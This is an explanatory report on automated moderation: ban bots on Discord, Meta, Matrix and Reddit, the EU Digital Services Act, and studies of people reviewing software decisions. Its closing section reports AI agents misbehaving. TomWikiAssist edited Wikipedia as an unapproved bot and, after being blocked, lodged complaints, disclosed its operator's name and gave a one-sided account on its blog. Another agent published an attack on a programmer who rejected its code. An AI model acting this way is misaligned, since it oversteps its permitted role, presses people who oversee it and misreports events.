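Discord could have checked more directly, because its staff were already reviewing the images. It could have counted the accounts that were still banned an hour after a reviewer cleared them. In a working system that number should be at or near zero, so even ten would have been a clear sign of a fault. Discord admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner and promised better safeguards, but did not describe them.

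### A wrong decision and a decision without effect

Meta's software followed its reviewers' instructions when it handled the cartoon. The decision to bank the image was wrong, and the entry stayed in force after hundreds of people had successfully challenged its results. Discord's reviewers were right about the accounts they cleared, but their decision had no effect. To users, the two failures would have looked much the same, since in both cases a harmless picture led to a penalty.

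The two cases call for different remedies. Requiring three reviewers to agree might have kept the cartoon out of Meta's bank. Extra reviewers would not have helped at Discord, where the reviewers' decisions were already correct but the software did not follow them. Discord needed a way to prevent the matching software from banning anyone, such as the restricted credential described earlier. If the software's credential had allowed it only to pause uploads, and a separate part of the platform had checked that credential, the platform would have rejected any attempt to ban an account. Whether this would have stopped the bug depends on where in Discord's systems the fault was, which the company did not explain.

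An expiry date could have helped in both cases, depending on how it was implemented. Discord's system was apparently supposed to lift restrictions automatically, but the bug prevented it from doing so. A restriction that ends only when a program lifts it will continue if that program fails. Storing an end time with the restriction is safer, because the platform then stops applying it after that time unless a reviewer extends it. Leases in computer networks work the same way.

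An expiry would have limited how long the mistake with the cartoon lasted but not the damage on the first day, because a bank that searches old posts could remove every existing copy within hours. A cap on total removals would have been more useful, with a pause after, say, 50 so that someone could check a sample. Large platforms may find such a low cap impractical for abuse imagery and terrorist videos, but it could work for a cartoon with a few thousand copies.

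Discord's penalties were also more severe. Its users lost access to their conversations and communities, while the Colombian user lost one comment for a month. In June 2026, shortly before Discord's apology, Meta's Oversight Board issued its first ruling on permanent account bans. The board called for a fair appeals process and clear information for users, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

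### What European law requires

European Union law already requires much of what the Board recommended to Meta about explanations and appeals. Three articles of the Digital Services Act are particularly relevant to automated enforcement, and they do not all cover the same services.

| Article | Services it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | All hosting services, meaning services that store content for their users, whatever their size | Give the affected user specific reasons for a restriction, including any use of automation |
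| 20 | Online platforms, except micro and small companies | Offer a free appeal for at least six months, and do not decide it by software alone |
| 23 | Online platforms, except micro and small companies | Suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning |

Under the Act, an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads its users' content to the public, as Facebook does. Discord is harder to classify because it combines private messages with large communities that anyone can join. The open communities probably count, but private conversations probably do not. A company is "small" if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The exemption for small companies does not apply to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large.

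Article 17 requires the platform to explain what it has done, for how long, and which facts and rule it relied on. The platform must also disclose whether software found the content and whether software was involved in the decision. If it has the user's contact details, it must send the explanation by the time the restriction begins. A banned Discord user in the EU should therefore have learned that image matching had led to the ban. Knowing this would help someone banned over a picture of a chessboard write a convincing appeal.

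The Act does not require companies to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content in high volumes. If a company ran the music forum from the earlier example, it would not have to send reasons to the spammers who advertised the fake ticket shop, but it would owe an explanation to the member whose warning about the shop the bot had removed by mistake. Since that mistake shows the bot cannot distinguish her warning from the spam, the safest approach is to send an explanation to everyone whose post it removes.

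Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on appeals. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the appeal shows that it was wrong. The article does not forbid software from making the original decision or helping with the appeal. If a reviewer upheld an appeal but a bug kept the ban in place, the article would help the user only by making the failure to lift the ban a clear breach. Discord's reviewers cleared accounts during a routine check, which may not have counted legally as an appeal.

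Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post "manifestly illegal" content, after a warning and for a reasonable time. Before suspending anyone, the platform must consider the individual case, including how many illegal items the person posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. A single match with a stored image would not satisfy that test. However, the article is not a general ban on permanent suspensions. It does not directly cover bans for breaking a platform's own rules when the content is legal, and platforms may act more strictly against serious crimes such as child sexual abuse.

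These duties fall on the company or organisation that provides the service. It is less clear how far they cover decisions by volunteer moderators, who do most of the enforcement on Wikipedia and in Reddit's communities. A volunteer who sets up a bot on one of these sites may therefore be bound only by the community's rules.

The Act would not have helped the Colombian user, who lived outside the EU and whose comment Meta removed before these duties took effect. Even if it had applied, Meta could have followed Article 20 in all 210 successful appeals and still left the cartoon in its bank. The three articles give each affected person a right to an explanation and a remedy, but none expressly requires a platform to re-examine the stored decision that caused the removals.

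Article 15 comes closer to the Board's request for error rates. It requires all but micro and small companies to report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. But a platform can give one figure for many systems, so a bank with an unusually high number of wrong entries may not stand out.

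## Shared ban lists applied by bots on Matrix and Reddit

On the chat network Matrix and on Reddit, volunteers keep shared lists of unwanted accounts, and bots enforce those lists in communities that other people run. When a moderator adds someone to a list, that person can lose access to many communities at once, including some whose rules they never broke.

### From one command to many bans

Anyone can set up a Matrix server, people with accounts on different servers can talk in the same rooms, and each room has its own moderators. The built-in tools remove a user from only one room at a time, according to *Community Moderation*, a guide from the Matrix project. A community with thirty rooms would have to ban a spammer thirty times. To avoid this, communities use a bot such as Mjolnir or Draupnir, which volunteers developed from Mjolnir's code.

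Suppose a user named John keeps insulting people. A moderator goes to the management room, a private room for controlling the bot, and types:

`!mjolnir ban coc user @john:example.com User keeps insulting people`

Here "coc" is the short name of a ban list for breaches of the code of conduct. Mjolnir adds a rule about John to that list. The list is itself a Matrix room, which holds hidden records instead of a conversation. Matrix's *MSC2313*, the proposal behind these lists, defines three fields for each rule: the target (a user, room or server), the recommended action, and a reason. The only standard action is a ban.

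Mjolnir then bans John from the rooms it protects. If he is not yet in one of them, the bot bans him when he joins or when someone invites him. If the list is public, other communities can subscribe their own bots to it, and those bots will ban John too, even if nobody there has read what he wrote.

Draupnir can let moderators decide whether to ban someone before they decide how widely the ban applies. When a moderator bans someone from a single room in the ordinary way, the bot asks in the management room whether to extend the ban to every protected room, according to Draupnir's *Managing users*. A subscribing community makes neither decision about John, because its one decision to trust the list covers every rule the list's keepers add later.

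A rule can target a single account, but the number of bans it can cause grows with every new subscriber and has no cap. Rules can also cover many accounts. Draupnir's documentation gives the example of a pattern that matches every username containing "spam" on one server, which would include a spam-removal bot named "spambot". The documentation warns that the effects of such patterns are hard to predict.

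The broadest rules ban whole servers. An attacker can set up a server and create a practically unlimited number of accounts on it, so banning them one by one doesn't work. Banning the server blocks them all, along with any innocent people who have accounts there.

A bot can also ban a user without a moderator starting the process. The moderators' guide to Mjolnir (2019) describes an optional feature that counts reports from users the moderators trust. When enough of these users report a message, the bot can remove it or ban its author. By default, three reports only trigger an alert to the moderators.

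### The bot's rank

Matrix gives each user in a room a power level, normally 0 for ordinary users, 50 for moderators and 100 for administrators. Communities commonly give the Mjolnir bot level 100. *Community Moderation* points out that anyone who can command the bot then has level 100 in every room it protects, and that the bot in effect owns those rooms.

Everyone in Draupnir's management room can give the bot commands, according to *Setting up Meowlnir (optional)*, matrix-docker-ansible-deploy's guide to installing a third bot, Meowlnir. A volunteer who joins only to help read reports could therefore ban people from every protected room. The bot acts with its own rank rather than the volunteer's, the same mismatch that made the confused deputy possible.

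The bot is given a high rank partly because blocking a server usually takes level 100, while level 50 is normally enough to ban a user. According to *Moderator bot*, a page from the Ubuntu operating system's community, a malicious user who tries to take over a room also cannot remove a bot that is an administrator. Ubuntu's operators can also use the bot to recover a room if all its human administrators leave or lose their accounts.

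Meowlnir takes commands only from the creators of its management room and from people with a high enough power level there, which is 50 by default. A community can also set up several management rooms, each covering different protected rooms, so that a moderator can control the bot in one chat room without controlling it in all the others.

Both Mjolnir and Draupnir can issue bans under the bot's name, which helps protect moderators from retaliation. Mjolnir's management room still records who ordered a ban. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, by contrast, the public should be able to see who directed a bot. A banned user on Matrix may see only the bot's name and a reason, and so has to appeal to a community without knowing who made the decision.

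### Conflicting rules and how a ban ends

Mjolnir's rules add up, and no rule can cancel another. If a community subscribes to five lists, its bot bans anyone who is on at least one of them. Suppose that each of *k* lists wrongly includes a share *e* of innocent users, and that the lists make their mistakes independently. The chance that an innocent user is on at least one list is:

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

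If each list wrongly includes one innocent user in 10,000, five lists together wrongly include roughly five in 10,000. Lists that copy from one another would overlap more, so fewer people would be affected, but each affected person would have to get several lists corrected.

Undoing a ban takes more effort than spreading it. Mjolnir's unban command normally only removes the rule from one list. To lift the ban in the rooms immediately, the moderator has to add an extra option, and another list may still trigger a new ban right away. Draupnir's unban command also needs an extra option to work in all rooms. If the moderator unbans the person in one room and asks the bot to extend that decision, Draupnir lifts the ban in every protected room and removes the rule from every list it can write to, but it cannot change a list that belongs to another community.

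A person may stay banned even after the list's keeper removes the wrong rule that caused the ban. In Meowlnir, each subscriber chooses for each list whether to lift such bans automatically. Meta had the opposite problem with the Colombian cartoon, when appeals restored individual copies but the wrong entry stayed in the bank and the software kept removing the cartoon.

Meowlnir lets a community overrule someone else's list. If several lists mention the same user, the bot follows the first one in the community's chosen order. Moderators can put their own list of exceptions first and add an "unban" rule to it. This prevents Meowlnir from banning the user again, but it does not lift a ban that a human or another bot placed earlier. Mjolnir and Draupnir ignore such rules, so communities that use those bots cannot import the exceptions.

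The format in *MSC2313* has no field for an end date. *Why was I banned from a Matrix room?*, a help page from the Matrix server 4d2.org, says Matrix has no clean way to set temporary bans. Moderators can ban someone for a month, but a person or a program has to lift the ban when the month is over.

One list, the *open-reg ban list*, avoids this by rechecking its entries. It covers servers where a program can open an account without an email check, a CAPTCHA or a registration token. Several volunteers run scanners that try to register on servers across the network. If a scanner succeeds, it adds a rule. The scanners return periodically and remove the rule once the server's owner has fixed the problem. If a result is unclear, they leave the list unchanged.

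The scanners add a newly discovered server to the list within ten seconds but remove servers automatically only on Saturdays, according to *Quickstart guide for moderationbots*. An owner who fixes a server on Sunday could wait most of a week, unless a volunteer intervenes or the owner asks the list's self-service bot for an immediate check. This automation is easier to defend than automatic bans for bad behaviour, because the scanner tests a plain fact that the owner can change.

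Subscribers could also set their own expiry for imported bans. SuperNETs, a network on the older chat system IRC, bans addresses that appear on three shared blocklists for 30 days, according to its *Ban Policy* (2026). The network checks the lists when someone connects, so an address that is still listed would presumably get a new ban. Once a ban ends, someone whose address is no longer listed can reconnect without appealing. Matrix bots could do the same by storing an end date with each imported ban.

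### Bot Bouncer on Reddit

BotDefense used to be Reddit's best-known volunteer list of harmful bots. When it closed in 2023, it covered 3,650 communities and listed 144,926 accounts, according to its closing notice. Its volunteers acknowledged that they had sometimes banned innocent accounts by accident and said they had developed new methods to reduce these mistakes.

The notice also reports that BotDefense added 10,070 accounts in January 2023 but only 5,517 in May, after it lost access to Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit posts. Communities that relied on BotDefense lost much of this protection without changing anything themselves.

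Bot Bouncer, an app on Reddit's developer platform, is modelled on BotDefense. Suspected bot accounts are submitted to a dedicated community, r/BotBouncer, where software and people classify them. The app checks new posts and comments in every community that has installed it. If the author has been classified as a harmful bot, the app bans the account, or removes or filters the post or comment, depending on the community's settings.

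A Reddit community's moderators approve a method of classifying accounts, much as a Matrix community approves a ban list. If software alone classifies an account and the community has chosen automatic bans, no person confirms the ban. Filtering is safer because moderators can review the post, but it adds work that they installed the app to avoid.

Because classification is central, a mistake has a single source and is easier to find than one spread across several Matrix lists. It is also easier to undo. Once an account is reclassified as human, the app lifts the bans it issued, so the wrongly banned person does not have to ask each community separately.

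Bot Bouncer's code is public, so both moderators and people who run spam bots can study how it works. ST47 kept the Wikipedia proxy bot's code private to keep abusers from studying it. Publishing the code seems more reasonable for an app that thousands of unconnected moderators might install, since they have no other way to judge it.

Volunteers list far fewer accounts than Reddit itself removes. Reddit takes down about 100,000 accounts a day, often before users see them, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). BotDefense added 10,070 accounts in January 2023, or about 325 a day. The figures are three years apart, and a volunteer list is most useful for the accounts that Reddit has missed.

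Reddit also plans to ask accounts that behave like bots to confirm that a person is behind them, without revealing who it is. This check could help with the worst error in a list of bots, which is including a human. Registered bots now carry an "App" label on their profiles, but the label doesn't establish that a bot is harmless.

### Who answers for an imported ban

Three parties contribute to a shared ban, and each could plausibly blame another.

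| | Matrix ban lists | Bot Bouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever names the account | Usually a moderator, who decides on the ban and adds the rule | Someone who submits the account for classification |
| The list's keeper | Decides who may add rules, and can remove wrong ones | Runs the classification, partly with software |
| The subscribing community | Chooses the lists and how its bot applies them | Installs the app and chooses between banning accounts and removing or filtering posts |

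*MSC2313* places most of the responsibility on the subscriber. It treats a rule as only a recommendation and relies on social trust, so a community should not use a list whose creator it does not trust.

Subscribers sometimes refer banned people to the source of the ban. In *Apeal a Ban on matrix*, a discussion on the forum of the software project GNOME, a user asked how to appeal a ban from GNOME's Matrix rooms, which they did not remember ever having been in. Someone replied that GNOME imports bans from a shared list, so the user should find out where the original ban came from and ask the moderators there to lift it.

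The user refused, and said the ban was for criticising how Matrix.org, the network's largest server, deals with spammers. This is only the user's account, and the ban may have been justified. But GNOME's moderators enforced it without knowing the reason and would not review it.

The bot on the server 4d2.org also relies on shared lists, but anyone can appeal any ban to the server's administrators, even without an account there. This arrangement is better because a subscriber can always make an exception in its own rooms, whatever the list's maintainer decides. But it requires volunteers with time to read appeals, and a small community may have subscribed to a list because it lacks them.

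A ban is difficult to appeal if nobody recorded the reason for it. In *Why I consider Matrix.org's Abuse team abusive*, a server operator describes subscribing to Matrix.org's lists and then hearing from a colleague who could not send an invitation. The colleague's server was on one of the lists, with no explanation, and the operator's bot had been enforcing the ban without the operator's knowledge.

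Matrix.org later banned the operator's moderation bot too, again without giving a reason. The operator suspected its name, "spambot", was the reason. The post gives only one side of a bitter dispute, but the missing reasons point to a real gap, since *MSC2313* makes the reason a required field while Mjolnir lets moderators omit it from the command. The operator stopped following Matrix.org's list and joined other operators in starting one that documents the reason for each ban.

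Subscribers may also have less choice than *MSC2313* assumes. *Draupnir bot*, a customer guide from the hosting company etke.cc, presents certain lists as mandatory. A group called Muninn Hall curates them, and its members include moderators, developers of the bots and developers of Matrix itself. Asgard, a service that hosts moderation bots, subscribes its Meowlnir bots to two lists by default, though customers can unsubscribe. The curators probably know more about spam on Matrix than anyone else, but a newcomer who accepts the default settings has hardly considered whether to trust them.

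### When the list itself is wrong

The fediverse is a network of independently run social media sites, and The Bad Space is a shared list of those that some people consider harmful. According to *It's possible to talk about The Bad Space without being racist*, a bug in an early version of the list temporarily added dozens of sites by mistake, including tech.lgbt and a site that trans women run for trans people.

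At first nobody knew that a bug had caused the entries. Other sites friendly to trans people were also on the list, and blocklists on Twitter had harmed trans users before, so the entries looked deliberate and led to a long dispute. A private moderation error affects the person who loses a post or an account, but a mistaken entry on a published list is also an accusation and can do harm even if no bot acts on it.

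### Which bans are worth sharing

The best argument for sharing ban lists is that spammers post at all hours, including when volunteer moderators are away. Asgard recommends shared lists because they give a community better protection without its own round-the-clock team. Once moderators in one community ban a spammer, the shared list keeps that spammer from posting in the others that use it. Ubuntu imports bans from servers it trusts and publishes its own, so each community benefits from the others' work.

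This argument is much stronger for spam than for bad manners. *Community Moderation* notes that communities with different codes of conduct can still largely agree on what spam is. It describes the common practice of keeping one list for spam and another for conduct, so that others can subscribe to the first alone. Asgard describes four widely available lists:

| List | What it covers | Who or what decides |
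|---|---|---|
| Community Moderation Effort | Spammers and scammers | Volunteers from the Matrix community |
| Huginn and Muninn Active Threats | Servers used in current attacks | Volunteers, who check every server by hand |
| Codestorm open registration | Servers with unsafe registration | Software |
| Matrix.org Code of Conduct | Any breach of Matrix.org's code, including trolling and rudeness | The Matrix.org Foundation |

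A community that subscribes to the last list adopts both Matrix.org's definition of rudeness and its judgement of each case. A blunt technical forum might then ban people for remarks its own members make every day. *MSC2313* warns that shared lists can divide established communities. Draupnir's *Managing policy lists* recommends the Community Moderation Effort list, which covers only spam.

A penalty can also become harsher when a ban is shared. According to *Quickstart guide for moderationbots*, Draupnir can automatically suspend an account on its home server when the account appears on a shared list. A moderator who meant to keep someone out of a few rooms might therefore lock that person out of the whole account until the server's administrator reviews the case. Suspending spammers on their home server protects everyone else, but for breaches of conduct, alerting the administrator would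 be fairer.

Shared bans do little against attackers who keep opening new accounts. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), a study of coordinated attacks on live streamers, found that many users wanted bans covering several channels. It found that such bans could prepare a community for the next attack, but would take effect too late to stop the current one, and that attackers using bots could easily get around them. *Matrix v1.18 release* (2026) describes a newer defence, in which servers in a room can ask a "policy server" to check a message so that it can be moderated before it spreads.

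The accuracy of the spam lists is hard to judge. Asgard describes the Community Moderation Effort's false positive rate as extremely low but gives no figure. It also recommends a different list run by one of its own maintainers. A community can test a list itself by having Meowlnir watch it and report new rules without acting on them. Moderators could do this for a month and check whether any of their regular members appear. The trial should come before any other bot enforces the list, since that bot would already have banned the members whose names might reveal a mistake.

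## Studies of moderators and software sharing decisions

A community that subscribes to someone else's ban list trusts many decisions it has not seen. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested similar trust in a statistical model. They asked people to specify in advance which comments the model could act on alone.

### Rules for when to trust a model

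Checking every decision a model makes takes too long when there are thousands of minor ones. Under *conditional delegation*, a person instead writes rules before the model goes live. In this experiment, each rule was a keyword. If a comment contained the keyword and the model predicted that it was toxic, the software would report it. Comments without a keyword stayed up, whatever the model predicted. Choosing "you" as a keyword therefore meant trusting the model to tell insults from ordinary uses of the word, which it did well on Wikipedia comments.

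The researchers recruited 240 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, and dropped six who did badly on a test of recognising toxic comments. Most of the rest knew little or nothing about moderation. Half the participants wrote rules for about 23,000 Wikipedia comments, which came from the same collection as the model's training data. The others wrote rules for 22,000 Reddit comments of a kind the model had not seen. Everyone had to write at least ten rules, and few wrote many more.

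Each half had four groups. One saw the model's prediction for each comment. A second also saw which words had led to the prediction. A third saw both, plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. The fourth group had no model, so every comment containing any of their keywords was reported, as it would be under a simple AutoModerator rule.

The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic.

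| Comparison | Wikipedia comments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Model with people's rules, against the model alone | More precise | More precise |
| Model with people's rules, against keywords alone | More precise | No better, and less precise overall for people who saw the list of 15 words |

Rules can have high precision and still miss most of the abuse, so the researchers also wanted the rules to catch many toxic comments. They combined both goals in a score, the number of reported comments that were toxic minus the number that were harmless, and paid bonuses based on it. On Wikipedia, all three groups with the model scored higher than the group without it.

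The rules could not make up for a poor model. Even among Reddit comments that the model scored at 0.93 or higher out of 1, only 58% were toxic. The researchers had also let a version of the model report comments in a Reddit community, whose moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false positives.

The explanations did not make anyone's rules more precise. The list of 15 words helped people write rules faster, but they tended to copy from it, and on Reddit only six of the words gave better precision than the model alone.

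### How this differs from confirming one case

Someone who writes such a rule approves a range of cases without deciding any of them, and the model then judges each comment separately. Two comments reported under the rule "you" may have nothing else in common, so a mistake about one is little evidence of a mistake about the other. Removals under a grant all depend on one decision, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The range is wider, though, and can include abuse that nobody has posted before.

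The two methods overlap in that a moderator who opens a grant also has to choose its scope. Lai and colleagues provide evidence about that choice. In their experiment, untrained people made useful choices after looking at existing comments, but a ready-made suggestion could lead them to a bad one. A scope proposed by a bot might have the same effect. The experiment had no caps, expiry or appeals, so it doesn't show how well those would limit the damage from a poor choice.

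### Later work with language models

The 2022 model was built on BERT, an early language model that needed thousands of labelled examples to learn the task. Newer models can apply a written policy directly. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann (2026) describes one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's policy and returns a decision with an explanation. She argues that a written policy still cannot fully control such a model.

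Moderation models still seem to do better on familiar data. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) compares models on the researchers' own collection of harmful content, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching harmful posts and not flagging harmless ones. SafePhi, which the researchers had trained on the same collection, scored 0.89, while OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74. These scores predate the current generation of models.

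*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) considers what would happen if software removed every tweet that a model flagged as hateful. In every language tested, the software would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the model scored highest, an average of 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Having people review the highest-ranked tweets first worked better, but preventing much of the exposure to hate speech would take roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

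Another possibility is to let the model decide when to ask a person. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios involving tasks such as sending emails and making purchases. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging whether a proposed action should go ahead. The models followed explicit rules almost perfectly. The scenarios did not involve moderation, but the results favour writing down a grant's limits over relying on a model to recognise doubtful cases.

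### What deleting comments did on Facebook

The case for automatic enforcement rests partly on accuracy, but enforcement may also change how people behave afterwards. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, measured this effect using 412 million comments that US adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022.

Facebook's software scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, the software hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author.

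A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is very similar to one just below it, so any sharp difference in what happens next is probably due to the deletion. The threshold did not settle every case, because users' reports led to some deletions below it and other systems spared some comments above it. The researchers corrected for this with a method called fuzzy regression discontinuity:

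effect of deletion = (jump in later behaviour at the threshold) / (jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold)

Suppose that users just above the threshold commit 0.06 fewer violations in the next week, and that the share of comments deleted rises by 50 percentage points. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations. The table shows the actual results, where a violation is any later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

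| What the researchers counted | Average just below the threshold | Change due to deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later violations in threads that had 20 comments or fewer | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in those threads | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Violations by a first-time offender in the next week | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Comments and posts by a first-time offender in the next week | 13 | −4.6 |

Most of the drop in violations in short threads came from other people, who had no sign that Facebook had deleted anything. They probably had less to react to. There was no clear effect in longer threads. First-time offenders were still committing fewer violations after four weeks, when their overall activity had largely recovered.

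Hiding comments had no clear effect on behaviour, which may be a drawback of the milder action suggested earlier for a forum whose moderators are asleep. But Facebook hid comments at a lower threshold, and hiding more serious ones might have worked better. Deterrence also matters little against a spammer who uses each account only once.

The study counted only violations that Facebook acted on, so a user who learned to phrase threats in a way the software missed would appear to have improved. The researchers did not check whether each deletion was correct, so the study can show how automatic removal affects later behaviour near a threshold, but not how often a bot with removal powers would delete the wrong posts. If people whose posts are wrongly deleted respond as first-time offenders did, each false positive would also reduce the member's activity on the forum by about a third for a week.

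### What open-source maintainers say about bots

In *Nip it in the Bud*, Hsieh, Kim and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 people who maintained or moderated open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. Half had used or considered automated moderation, but most were not using a moderation bot.

False alarms were a common complaint. One project's Sentiment Bot, which replies to comments it classifies as toxic, reacted when the project's founder called one of its own features "rubbish". Another tool, alex, flagged the word "master", which was then a standard technical term in a program the project depended on. Maintainers also worried that people writing in a second language might set off a bot without meaning to offend anyone. They expected bots to miss passive-aggressive remarks and quarrels that had started elsewhere.

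Someone has to read whatever a bot flags, so each false alarm adds work. One maintainer's team had learned to ignore some of a bot's reminders about inactive discussions. Another maintainer described arguments about flagged words that took time away from the project's normal work and irritated even people who agreed with the aim of the flagging. Some maintainers saw uses for bots, such as giving a first reply to an angry user, and one liked that a bot's warning felt less personal.

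Fourteen interviews are enough to identify problems but not to estimate how common they are. Several of the opinions were also guesses about tools the interviewee had never used. The researchers first contacted projects with moderation bots, but most of the owners had little experience of moderating. These owners had a bot because it came with a template project they had copied.

Moderators would also get a notice whenever the bot proposed a grant or asked to renew one. If they learned to ignore these notices, the grants would expire and some spam would stay up.

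### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

At Discord, reviewers made the right decision, but the software failed to carry it out. A bot can also draft a mistaken grant that a moderator approves without noticing the error.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had supplied the figures, but they had prepared the figures themselves and put in the mistakes. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be caught only by understanding the rules for what counted.

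Participants who had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected made fewer rejections, including fewer rejections of correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

These rates greatly affect how many approved grants are mistaken. Suppose that 5% of a bot's proposals are wrong and that a moderator approves all the correct ones. If the moderator catches 82% of the wrong ones, about 0.9% of the approved grants will be mistaken. If the moderator catches 31%, about 3.5% will be. The 2% assumed for the music forum is between these figures. Mistakes about what a rule means, as with the Colombian police cartoon, are probably the more common kind in moderation.

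How software presents its advice also matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had people in Germany report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggestion with a reason, while another 150 saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone in these two groups received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

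| What people saw | Errors when the advice was right | Errors when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 13.3% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 18.0% | 26.0% |

If these figures are accurate, the arguments reduce errors overall when the advice is wrong more than about one time in seven. They also slowed people down by about half a minute when the advice was right. Wrong advice did the most harm when it named a closely related offence.

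Choosing the right law did not make people choose milder penalties. When the advice named an overly broad offence, more than 80% of both groups picked a severe action such as removal. A moderator who confirms a grant should therefore consider separately whether the post broke a rule and whether the proposed action is proportionate.

A third group worked without advice, but the researchers' accuracy tests compare only the two groups that had it. The 54% measures how much worse people did with wrong advice than with right advice, not how they would have done alone. *Power Echoes* (2026) compares moderators with and without suggestions in an experiment where 50 people judged conflicts between a stronger and a weaker party. Those working alone showed five biases in favour of the stronger party, and the biases persisted among those who saw suggestions. The experiment measured bias, so it gives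 no error rate for either group.

Working moderators may well miss more than these volunteers did. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) notes that commercial moderators typically review hundreds of items a day and have seconds to decide on each. Beck's participants averaged 48 seconds on each of the later tables, and they had good reason to stay alert because four of the seven suggestions in that part were wrong. Long sessions may make this worse, as they did in the Claude Code test.

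### What a direct test would need

None of these studies directly tests an arrangement in which a moderator confirms an action and a bot then repeats it. The conditional delegation experiment covers the choice of scope, and the experiments on AI advice cover the decision to approve. A direct test would follow each grant of permission from confirmation to expiry, and compare the mistakes and moderator workload with those that result when moderators decide every case themselves.

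Such a test would be slow because the most harmful event is rare. If 2% of confirmations are wrong, a forum that opens ten grants a day will have only about 20 wrong confirmations in a hundred days. Researchers could speed this up by planting wrong proposals, but moderators who saw them often would become unusually careful. Over several months, a platform could instead plant a few proposals to remove harmless posts among the real ones, prevent the bot from acting on them, and count how many its moderators approved.

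## AI agents on Wikipedia and in the matplotlib project

Besides approving proposals from their own bots, moderators have to deal with software that strangers run. In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which then complained about how they had treated it. A month earlier, another agent had published an attack on a volunteer programmer who rejected its code. Both agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own.

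### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March, mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the distant future. The Wikipedian describes that article as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

Volunteers called patrollers, who review every new article, recognised the writing as a language model's and flagged it on 6 March. According to ForkLog, an editor named SecretSpectre noticed the account first and contacted it. The agent replied that it was an AI built with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It disclosed this on its user page and promised there to take responsibility for the accuracy of its work. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a human operator has that responsibility.

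Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for being an unapproved bot. Editors also tried to stop the agent by posting text for it to read, with mixed results.

Wikipedia usually lets blocked users keep editing their own talk pages. Less than a week after the block, Lebleu asked the agent on its talk page what its purpose had been. A day later the agent answered at length and gave the full name of the person it said was its operator.

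The agent then posted a complaint on the same page, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot, and that editors had interfered with its participation in the discussion. It also described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. The block prevented it from posting on the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file one for it. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page.

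The objection to questions about the agent's operator was weak, because the agent had volunteered the operator's name and Wikipedia's bot rules gave editors good reason to ask.

The agent continued the dispute on its own blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a post in which the agent protested that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own topics. In another post, the agent called the block fair but portrayed the editors as hostile and left out the complaint it had made against them. It also wrote about the dispute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

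### Why the operator's name was a problem

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, later told 404 Media that he ran the agent. According to Gizmodo, he thought Wikipedia was missing important material that the agent could probably add. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) adds that he told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. He considered the ban an overreaction. He also said he might have suggested the blog posts, so it is unclear how much of the dispute the agent started by itself.

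Until Jacobs spoke, the agent's own statements were the only evidence editors had of who ran it. Language models often make up plausible details, so the name could have belonged to someone with no connection to the account. If the name was correct, repeating it could have broken Wikipedia's strict rule against "outing", or revealing a user's real identity without their consent. The rule assumes that a person reveals the identity. The Wikipedian asks whether any human is responsible when an automated account publishes the name, and whether it matters if the name is right.

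Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators identify themselves by their Wikipedia account instead of a legal name, which avoids most of this difficulty. If TomWikiAssist had named an account, editors could have asked the account's owner to confirm the connection without anyone having to publish a real name. The confirmation would be useful evidence only if the agent could not also log in to that account.

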